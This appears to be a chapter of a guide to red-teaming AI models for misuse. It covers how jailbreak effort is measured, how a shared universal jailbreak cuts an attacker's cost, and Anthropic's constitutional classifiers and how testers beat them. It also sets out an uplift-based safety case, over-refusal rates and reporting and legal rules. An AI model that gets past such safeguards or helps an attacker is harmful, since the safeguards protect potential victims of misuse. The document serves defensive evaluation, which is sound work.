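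Gray Swan's November competition shows how much the effort depends on the attacker. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or once for every 36 messages. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all. The share of messages that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest.

### Why the results need not conflict

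The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on GPT-5.5 in six hours, while Timm and colleagues found none in any domain on the same model. If one specialist had done the institute's work at $200 an hour, the labor would have cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the limit that FAR.AI gives for models on which it found nothing.

Both results can be right, because the institute's experts could adapt their approach to the model's responses, while FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI had also updated its safeguards between the two tests. The six-hour figure doesn't include the experts' years of experience or the tools they already had.

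The three organizations also measure different things:

| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Experts who adapt to the system | Fixed combinations of mostly public methods | Attacks from public competitions |
| Success | A jailbreak that works across many requests | At least 75% of the requests in a domain | One break |
| Result | Hours of expert work | Dollars spent on queries | Chance per attempt |

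A model could break on 3% of Gray Swan's attempts and still have no jailbreak that meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

Results can also depend on which safeguards were switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model that the biosecurity organization tested. An early version without the separate biological filters rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all such requests. The versions with full safeguards had always refused them. A tester timing a bypass could have reported almost no effort for the early version and a great deal for the full product, even though both used the same underlying model.

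### When someone shares a costly bypass

Suppose a specialist spends 100 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for the fictional assistant. At $200 an hour, plus $4,000 for queries and other AI models, the discovery costs $24,000. The novice in the developer's threat model has $2,000 and little skill, and could not have found it. Then the specialist posts the method online:

| Day | What happens | What the bypass costs the novice |
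|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody else knows the method | $24,000, if the novice hires the specialist |
| 1 | The specialist posts it | A $20 subscription and 20 minutes |
| 6 | The developer blocks the posted version | $1,000, if somebody can adapt it for a fee |
| 8 | Somebody posts an adapted version | $20 and 20 minutes again |

The assistant's safeguards did not change between day 0 and day 1, yet the novice's cost of getting past them fell by more than 99.9%. A developer that reported only the discovery cost would have implied that bypassing the safeguards was out of the novice's reach. It should report the discovery cost, the reuse cost and how quickly it can block a published method. If the assistant were an open-weight model, the cost would stay at its day 1 level permanently.

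Anthropic's draft severity scale scores these two kinds of effort separately, with one score for how easy a jailbreak is to obtain and another for how easily someone could turn it into an attack. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person has reported in confidence, gets the lowest score for how easy it is to obtain. The same jailbreak gets the highest score once it is public. According to Ferreira, the Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating system also accounts for how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.

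Sharing also helps to explain FAR.AI's low prices, because other people had already done most of the discovery. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, anyone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a search engine.

### What effort measures leave out

A bypass is little use to an attacker if the answers are wrong. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. They cite earlier work in which jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, and more recent research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. Developers should therefore not rely on jailbreaks making answers worse. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks extract answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It also cautions that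 its measure of compliance does not show whether a novice could use the information.

Most of these figures also leave out the risk of being caught. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, and its prices include nothing for banned accounts. A criminal who sent that many would leave a long record of what they were planning. The fictional novice has five accounts, so they could not use a method that costs $58 in queries but triggers 20 bans. But an attacker who copies a published method may need only a few messages and attract no attention. Developers should therefore report how many bans a campaign would have triggered, along with the hours and money it took.

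The effort needed to get past one product's safeguards also matters less if an equally capable product is easier to bypass. If one model refuses, attackers will probably try others, as FAR.AI points out, so strengthening the fictional assistant's safeguards may only send the novice to a competitor. The developer can still meet its own requirement in that case, but the public is not much safer. To turn a figure in hours or dollars into an estimate of risk, the developer must also separately estimate how many people would be willing to spend that much.

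## Turning findings into fixes and release decisions

The fictional developer's coverage table includes one successful attack, in which a tester who wrote in Hindi and disguised the wording of a request got the assistant's agent to help plan an attack. Under the developer's requirement, this version fails if even one success is confirmed. The developer has to confirm the finding, fix its cause, and then decide whether the repaired product is safe enough to release.

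### From a finding to a fix

Engineers first try to reproduce the finding by using new accounts to send the same conversation repeatedly to the same version of the product. For example, the method might work in 8 of 20 attempts, with two experts confirming that the answers meet the success criterion.

To rate the finding, testers try the method on the other 29 goals. If it works on nearly all of them, it is a universal jailbreak, and the developer should first switch off the affected feature. If it works on only four, the finding is still serious, but engineers have time to look for the cause.

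They can do this by running the conversation with one safeguard switched off at a time. In this case they find two faults. The input filter misses disguised requests in Hindi, and nobody connected the output filter to the agent. Retraining the input filter would fix only the first fault.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at Anthropic, in which a report at first looked like a universal jailbreak of the company's new filters. The filters had flagged the harmful answers, but an error in the surrounding software, which better filters would not have fixed, let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the flag.

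Once the cause is clear, the developer can choose among four kinds of fix:

| Fix | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse | No legitimate user needs the help | May make the model refuse similar harmless requests |
| Retrain, add or reconnect a filter | The harm is recognizable from the conversation | Attackers look for wording that the filter misses |
| Restrict access | Some users need the help for legitimate work | Criminals may borrow or steal a verified account |
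| Monitor use and ban accounts | The harm builds up over many requests | The first answers have already gone out |

Access rules are especially useful for dual-use requests. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 at three access levels. Most people get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get more precise safeguards for work such as analyzing malicious software. A more permissive version is available for specialized tasks such as authorized red-teaming, with stricter checks on who is using it. A developer with such a scheme can respond to a dual-use finding by limiting the capability to a higher access level instead of refusing it to everyone.

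### Why patching the reported examples is not enough

Suppose engineers connect the output filter, then add the tester's conversation and 20 paraphrases of it to the input filter's training data. They rerun all 21, and the safeguards block every one. The tester then writes 40 new versions of the same idea, and 14 of them (35%) succeed. A developer that stopped after the first retest would have announced a fix that an attacker could get around within a few tries.

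A proper retest includes the original conversations, new variations from the person who found the method, and attempts by testers who have not seen the examples used to make the fix. Even if all 40 new versions had failed, the success rate for that kind of variation could have been as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Clymer and colleagues suggest creating many variations of each jailbreak and giving each one to a different tester, because jailbreaks may be too rare for ordinary testing to show how well patches work. They also suggest keeping the team that builds the safeguards from seeing the harmful requests used in the evaluation.

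The fictional developer also has to restart its 30 campaigns after each fix, which costs $240,000 each time. It makes sense to fix several findings and retest them cheaply before paying for the full set again.

Engineers then check for over-refusal by running the same legitimate security requests before and after the fix. Suppose refusals rise from 3% to 4% overall, within the developer's 5% limit, but from 4% to 22% among Hindi requests to the agent. The filter is probably treating Hindi itself as a sign of misuse, and the developer should correct that before release even though the overall rate is within the limit.

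### Watching for new bypasses after release

Many more people will attack the product after release than before, so the search for bypasses has to continue. A bug bounty gives them a reason to report what they find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute think bounties could help keep safeguards effective after release, but warn that sorting and managing the reports could take considerable work.

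A bounty is of little use if the developer ignores the reports. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release. Its head and coauthors complain in AI Frontiers that developers dispute how serious findings are, set the timetable for fixes alone and do not promise to act. They write as people who report bypasses, and developers may have good reasons to reject some reports. The fictional developer could still avoid most such disputes by publishing its deadlines in advance. It might promise to answer reports within one day, block or restrict a confirmed universal jailbreak within three days, and complete and retest a lasting fix within 30 days.

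The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues goes further by retraining its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks and buying jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

### Government findings that changed safeguards

The best-documented cases of this cycle involve government testers. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute began looking for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about weekly until OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

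The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its filters further. Several faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. As with Anthropic's software error, training the filters would not have fixed them.

OpenAI reports that by the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its experts could still develop universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that triggered many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have lost their account, though someone who copied a finished jailbreak might have kept theirs.

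In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found two flaws in OpenAI's agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers made this early judgment, but OpenAI says CAISI's own team did. Closing the report at that point would have left a serious vulnerability in place. The finished attack using these flaws succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

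The clearest example of fixing an underlying weakness comes from Anthropic. Government testers developed a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's filters did not detect. Anthropic says it responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, rather than just blocking that jailbreak. It handled some simpler findings with ordinary patches.

NIST also credits CAISI's work with security improvements at both companies. All these accounts come from organizations that took part, and none gives attack success rates before and after the fixes. They are good evidence that findings led to changes, but they provide little indication of how much safer the products became.

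Sometimes outsiders cannot check the fix. A configuration problem prevented the UK institute from testing OpenAI's final fix for the universal jailbreak it had found in GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An assessor should record that the developer has responded to such a finding but should not yet close it.

### Constitutional classifiers, before and after

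Anthropic has published much more detail about one safeguard, its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and has an AI model generate thousands of examples of each. It trains the classifiers on these examples, including versions that are translated into other languages or that imitate known jailbreaks. When a new threat appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

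Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. The team offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 submitted reports showed the model answering all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of 3,000 hours is therefore cautious, although the estimate relies partly on self-reported hours.

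The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a demonstration system covering the same subject, as its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes.

| | Prototype | Improved version | Public challenge |
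|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | All CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 automated prompts | 339 participants |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours over two months | – | About 3,700 hours over a week |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | Not published |
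| Extra computing cost | High | 23.7% | Not published |

Combining the best figures from different columns would be a mistake because they describe different versions. The version that went thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak refused almost half of all traffic. The human testers in the study never attacked the version whose refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points. That increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of subjects, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

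A fairer comparison ran the same sample of prompts from the human testing on different setups. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, 14% with refusal training, 2% when an input filter was added, and 0.5% with both filters. Filters therefore helped much more than refusal training. The starting figure was probably low because testers often changed a question's meaning to get it past the filters, so even the answers from a model with no safety training often did not count.

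The testers also learned to exploit the judge. It awarded points for each expected detail, so very long answers could score well without being much use to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the scoring was the weakest part of the system.

In the public challenge, the safeguards held for five days. On the last two days, four entrants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one entry to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four entrants $55,000 in total. The challenge was easier than real misuse because an automated judge told entrants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic deliberately left the filters unchanged all week. With monitoring and daily patches, an attacker might have needed longer. Even so, someone found a universal jailbreak within days of the paper's release.

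### What came next

Anthropic published a successor in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had exposed two classes of attack that exploited the old design's separate checks on requests and answers. The company replaced the input filter with an "exchange" filter that reads each answer together with the request. This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so the team put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final version, a small program called a probe checks all traffic for signs of harmful content in the model's internal calculations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger filter.

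Testers had to answer eight forbidden questions. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that answered more than five with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per million queries | Cost compared with old design | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
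| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first system, which is a large and convincing saving. It also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two rates come from different kinds of measurement. Compared with the old design in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

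The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, and the 14 vulnerabilities were distributed between them at random, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one in the final version. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. However, other results also suggest an improvement, since testers found four universal jailbreaks in the old design, after an average of 27 hours each, and none in the final version in about 1,736 hours.

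According to a footnote in the paper, participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version could also have a universal jailbreak that participants missed.

### A safety case for the release decision

Even a well-tested fix leaves some risk, so the developer needs a way to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Few real products could keep passing the fictional developer's simple rule that a single successful attack fails a version. Clymer and colleagues instead propose a safety case in which the developer estimates how much harm the assistant adds and compares the estimate with a threshold set in advance.

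The developer first plots an evasion-cost curve for each tester. Each tester receives a set of harmful requests that represents the whole path to an attack. The curve shows how many requests the tester has gotten the model to fulfill against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). A steady climb means that every request takes new work, while a sudden jump suggests that the tester has found a universal jailbreak. The developer then adds time for account bans, combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

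The uplift model turns these hours into risk. Its inputs are:

- *a*, the number of serious attempts at misuse in a year
- *D*, the average damage from a successful one
- *f*(*t*), how likely an attempt is to last for time *t*
- *p*(*t*), the chance that an attempt lasting for time *t* succeeds

Experts estimate *p*(*t*) for a world without the assistant and for a world with an unguarded one. The expected damage without the assistant is

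*R*<sub>none</sub> = *aD* ∫ *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

and with the guarded assistant it is

*R*<sub>post</sub> = *aD* ∫ *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Uplift is *R*<sub>post</sub> − *R*<sub>none</sub>. The first equation as published uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant. This appears to be a mistake, because under the definitions it should use the curve without any assistant.

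The evasion-cost curves determine *p*<sub>post</sub>. If a novice makes *Q* requests per day and needs an extra time *E*(*r*) to get past the safeguards for *r* requests, then

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*),

where *p*<sub>pre</sub> is the curve for the unguarded assistant. In other words, the novice makes the same progress but takes longer. Someone who spends 30 days on the attack and 30 days getting past safeguards has the same chance after 60 days as someone who used an unguarded model for 30.

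### A worked example

Suppose novices make 50 attempts a year and spend 60 days on each, for a total of 3,000 days of work. Each day of work has a 0.005% chance of success without AI and a 0.02% chance with an unguarded model. These chances are small enough to add together. Safeguards that double the time needed halve the daily chance with the model to 0.01%.

| Situation | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
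|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 3,000 × 0.005% = 0.15 | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 3,000 × 0.02% = 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Guarded assistant | 3,000 × 0.01% = 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Guarded, with a shared universal jailbreak for one month | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| Guarded, with a shared universal jailbreak all year | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The safeguards remove two-thirds of the uplift. If a successful attack causes $100 million of damage, the assistant adds $15 million a year in expected damage instead of $45 million.

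A shared universal jailbreak removes this benefit, because anyone who has it can use the assistant as if it were unguarded. Each month that the jailbreak works adds 0.025 expected successes. If the threshold is an uplift of 0.2 over the year, the developer has two months to block the jailbreak.

Stronger safeguards reduce uplift only until it reaches zero, because a novice who finds the assistant too slow can use ordinary tools instead, with 0.15 expected successes. If safeguards made the work take four times as long, the assistant would be no better for the novice than those tools. If they made it take ten times as long, the formula would give 0.06 expected successes and an uplift of −0.09, as if the assistant prevented attacks. Some novices may waste weeks on the assistant before giving up on it, but a developer should not count that delay as a benefit of its safeguards. It should use the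 higher of the success curves for the guarded assistant and for no assistant.

### Response policies and deadlines

The hypothetical developer follows three policies:

1. Before release, it tests both the model's capabilities and the safeguards, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. After release, it keeps testing. Testers may spend months on an attack, and may search the internet or buy jailbreaks as a real attacker would.
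3. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within one month. It can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but they show how to check it. They simulated many misuse attempts that were already under way when a universal jailbreak appeared. With their example inputs, the annual rate of harm took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to benefit from the jailbreak. A one-month response was therefore fast enough.

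In the worked example, the chance of success is the same on every day of an attempt, so the annual rate doubles as soon as the jailbreak appears. The example's two-month limit applies to the total over a year. A developer should therefore run the simulation with its own estimates and rehearse its response before release.

The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not attract more attackers. If publicity doubled the number of attempts to 100 a year, and the jailbreak worked all year, the expected number of successes would be 1.2. The uplift over the original 0.15 would then be 1.05 instead of 0.45.

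### The claims an assessor has to check

The safety case supports one main claim, that the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above the threshold. The table lists the claims beneath it:

| Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The assistant could exceed the threshold only by helping novices along one path to harm | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| The developer will correct a growing risk within a month | Its written policies |
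| The main red-team test does not overstate the safeguards | Representative requests, safeguards no stronger than the real ones, capable testers, and a model that behaves the same in tests as in use |
| The estimated delays from bans and other separately tested safeguards are cautious | A separate team's attempts to get around bans, adjusted by experts |
| The uplift model does not understate the current risk | Expert assessment |
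| It does not understate how fast risk would grow if the safeguards suddenly failed | Simulations and expert assessment |
| The estimated risk a month ahead is below the threshold | The calculation itself |
| The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective | The developer's commitments, and the lack of outsiders able and motivated to remove them |

This structure lets an assessor see which claim a new finding affects. A jailbreak in Hindi, for example, casts doubt on whether the test requests were representative. But the main claim depends on all eight supporting claims. If an assessor were 95% confident in each, and the doubts were unrelated, the chance that all eight were true would be only 66%. Much of the evidence is also expert judgment or the developer's own promises, which outsiders can question but not easily test.

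The inputs are just as uncertain. If an unguarded model's daily chance of success were 0.04% instead of 0.02%, the guarded assistant's uplift would triple from 0.15 to 0.45. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is usually better than no model. Developers can choose cautious numbers, but too much caution causes false alarms and needlessly burdens companies.

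The method is hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests, because even safeguards that block most requests may let enough through. It also works poorly when an attack takes less time than a patch. If the fictional novice needed the assistant for only one afternoon, neither daily patches nor a one-month deadline would help. The test requests may also miss some routes to harm when there are many.

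According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore documents modeled on safety cases and ways to estimate the remaining risk from safeguard tests. For now, the uplift model seems most useful for comparing options and identifying which assumptions matter. An estimate just below the threshold is a poor basis for release if a small change in one input would push it above.

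### Red-teaming among other safeguards

Red-teaming guides these decisions but does not itself block any misuse. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review published in August 2026, sorts current practice into five measures on three levels. The last column below shows what happens to each when a developer releases an open-weight model:

| Level | Measure | After an open-weight release |
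|---|---|---|
| Model | Filtering the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | Still has an effect, because the model never learned the material |
| Model | Post-training, such as refusal training | Users can remove it by fine-tuning |
| Deployment | Monitoring | Does not reach private copies |
| Deployment | Access control | Does not reach private copies |
| Governance | Evaluations before deployment, including red-teaming | Last chance to act on a finding before copies spread |

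According to GovAI, these evaluations inform the decision to release a model, including the conditions of release and the design of its safeguards, and help developers improve the safeguards afterwards. The second use mostly doesn't apply to open-weight models, because developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

Data filtering is therefore of special interest for open-weight models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing dangerous material before training could produce safeguards that are hard to undo. O'Brien says simple filtering seems effective at keeping unsafe knowledge out of a model, though it has limitations and questions remain open.

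Fixing a red-team finding by filtering pretraining data takes time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments with pretraining data can be expensive and error-prone, and that results come slowly. Filtering may also work less well against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because defenders need much of the same information that the fictional novice wants. Removing it could make the assistant useless for security work.

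The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little evidence of how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, and notes that developers differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards.

If the fictional developer wants to release its model with open weights, it should have testers fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. It should base its decision on the unguarded uplift of 0.45 a year, unless it can show that some protection survives fine-tuning. Continued testing and correction within a month would no longer protect anyone from a downloaded copy. The developer could still argue that the model is too weak to help with a serious attack, or that society is well enough prepared, both of which the UK AI Security Institute lists as alternatives to relying on safeguards. If neither argument holds and 0.45 is above the threshold, the developer should keep the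 model on its own servers.

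## Reporting results and having outsiders check them

Suppose the fictional developer has repaired both faults behind the Hindi jailbreak, and none of 30 new campaigns against the repaired assistant had a confirmed success. The developer could announce that 1,200 hours of expert testing found no way to misuse the product. The announcement would be true, but outsiders could not tell from it what counted as misuse, who the experts were or how high a failure rate the test could have missed.

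### What a report has to contain

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for reporting a clean result. The developer completes it once for each model and each category of harm, before the result goes into a safety case. The fields fall into six groups:

| Group | What the template asks for | The fictional developer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Category of harm and threat model, method of attack, what counts as one trial | Help for a novice with a large cyberattack; testers who adapt; one campaign |
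| The counts | Exact numbers of trials and harmful successes, answers collected per prompt, correlation between similar trials, effective number of trials | 30 campaigns and no successes; two campaigns per tester, treated as fully correlated, so effectively 15 trials |
| Precision | Upper limit on the failure rate, with and without correlation; the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, and its chance of detecting it | 18% and 9.5%; designed to detect a failure rate of 20%, with a 96% chance of doing so |
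| Weight of the evidence | Success rates against a positive control and an acceptable model, the resulting strength of evidence, the strength required | 9 of 10 control campaigns succeeded; at most 10% assumed for an acceptable model; the odds of an unacceptable version had to fall to a hundredth |
| Reach | Distance from real use, consistency across rewordings, gap between known and held-out attacks | No real attacks to compare with yet; no successes in known or held-out families |
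| The claim | The strongest claim the test supports, and whether the harm may be too rare for such a test | At 95% confidence, no more than about 18% of campaigns like these would succeed; the test cannot show that failures are rarer |

The claim in the last row is much weaker than the announcement, although both describe the same 30 campaigns. If a harm may be too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

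Kaur thinks that completing the template mostly means reporting what developers already know. That is true of the counts, but the positive control needs extra campaigns, which a small company may not have run. A company that has not run them should leave the field blank, so that readers know they cannot judge how good the testers were at finding failures.

The template has no field for the chance that the testers share a blind spot. A shared blind spot can make the calculated strength of the evidence far too high, so the developer should describe that risk in words.

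Kaur designed the template for the statistics of a clean result, and an assessor of misuse testing needs several other facts:

- the version tested, the dates and which safeguards were switched on
- the testers' skills, hours, pay, instructions and ties to the developer
- the success criterion and the judge's error rates
- the rate of over-refusal for the same version
- the hours, money and account bans behind each bypass in earlier versions
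- what the developer fixed, who retested it and which findings remain open

The report should also list every departure from the original plan. Kaur recommends pre-registration, in which the developer records the categories of harm, target rates, sampling method and decision criteria before deciding whether to release the model. If the fictional developer had planned 40 campaigns and stopped at 30, readers could see this and ask why.

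### The review of nine disclosures

Developers' reports have often lacked basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result in them gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no rate of harm. It was probably the 4 prompts in 328 from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. None of the documents reported how strongly the results of similar prompts were correlated.

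Without the number of failures and the number of trials, readers cannot tell how precise a reported failure rate is. One failure in 100 trials and 100 failures in 10,000 are both 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.03% to 5.4% in the first case and 0.8% to 1.2% in the second.

Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately. It covers only nine documents, the newest of which is now a year and a half old. Some later publications are better. For example, Anthropic's January 2026 paper on its classifiers gave the number of serious vulnerabilities and the number of test queries for each system. The review therefore shows that poor reporting was normal until mid-2025, but not how common it is today.

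### What a developer may withhold

Publishing a working jailbreak would give attackers the help that the safeguards are meant to block. That is a good reason to keep some details secret, but it does not apply to most of what an assessor needs:

| Safe to publish in most cases | For restricted readers only |
|---|---|
| The success criterion in general terms | The exact harmful requests |
| The numbers of campaigns and successes | Transcripts of successful campaigns |
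| The broad family of attack | The working method |
| Hours and money spent | Tools that would let others repeat the attack |
| Whether a fix passed its retest | The details of faults that remain open |

Restricted readers might include a government institute, a regulator or an independent evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. They need permission to say publicly whether the summary matches the full record. Otherwise the developer could show them everything and still publish a misleading summary.

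Some rules already let companies publish less than they report to regulators or keep on file. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their most advanced models, and to publish a summary if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out material that would weaken the safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

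The fictional developer could do the same. If it leaves something out of its report, it should say why and name who has seen the missing part. Outsiders can't easily challenge a claim that material was "withheld for security" when none of them knows what the material is.

### What independent evaluators add

Kaur argues that developers have a conflict of interest, because they profit if their own tests find nothing, and that independent evaluation can remedy this while better methods cannot. The evaluators' distinctive job, in Kaur's view, would be to judge whether a test's size, coverage and held-out attacks are good enough to support the claim based on it. This differs from running more attacks and may require a statistician as well as a hacker.

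For example, an evaluator checks the fictional developer's logs and finds that two of the 30 campaigns attacked an old version. Removing them raises the simple upper limit only from 9.5% to 10.1%. But if the evaluator also finds that the output filter was stricter during testing than in the product on sale, all 30 campaigns lose most of their value as evidence. A reader of the published summary could not have found either problem.

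Kaur found that the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and Anthropic's safety policy all emphasize whether safety carries over to new attacks more than how large the tests are or how closely they resemble real use. Kaur attributes this to a lack of common standards rather than bad intentions.

Outside evaluators vary in how independent they are of the developer. A firm may depend on the developer for its next contract, and a government institute may depend on the developer for access to the model, as the British institute did with Mythos 5.1. An assessor should ask who chose the evaluators, who paid them, which version of the model they received, how long they had it, and whether they could publish without the developer's approval.

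### Legal duties and what they leave open

A company can meet a duty to test by running a poor test. Criteria for good testing let outsiders identify one, but most current rules are stronger on duties than on criteria.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations pose this risk. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Act as adopted allowed the European Commission to enforce them with fines starting a year later. The article does not specify how skilled the testers must be, how long they must work or what counts as a failure.

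The code of practice provides some of that detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the duties in Article 55. Meta is not on the list.

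The Safety and Security chapter comes closest to criteria for a good misuse test. Signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods that bring out the most a model can do. Their testers have to match the abilities of the relevant misusers. Signatories also agree to use qualified independent external evaluators, with two exemptions:

1. The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
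2. The company looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exemptions are reasonable but easy to apply too broadly. Two products can use equally safe models while only one has its output filter connected. A company that claims the second exemption should be able to show when it started looking, whom it asked and what it offered to pay.

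The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation, but some states have passed laws. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law sets a minimum standard for red-teaming.

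### Technical standards

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard announced in January 2026, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. It requires developers who follow it to test a system's security before release, and recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. The standard mainly covers protecting AI systems from attack, so a product could meet it and still help a novice attack a hospital.

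ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, an international specification for red-teaming, is at an early stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, gives April 15, 2025, as the start of work and lists the specification as an approved work item, meaning that the committee has agreed to write it. Because the document is unfinished, a developer cannot yet claim to follow a final version.

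OWASP, a nonprofit known for its guides to software security, published the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on October 20, 2026. It divides red-teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the points of attack, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The manual, which is voluntary, covers text models, agents, and products that handle images or audio. It calls for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

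| Rule or standard | Status in early December 2026 | Duty to test? | Criteria for testing well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on the most advanced models | Yes | Only "state of the art" |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, in use since 2025 | For signatories | Yes, in general terms |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Companies must follow their own published framework | No |
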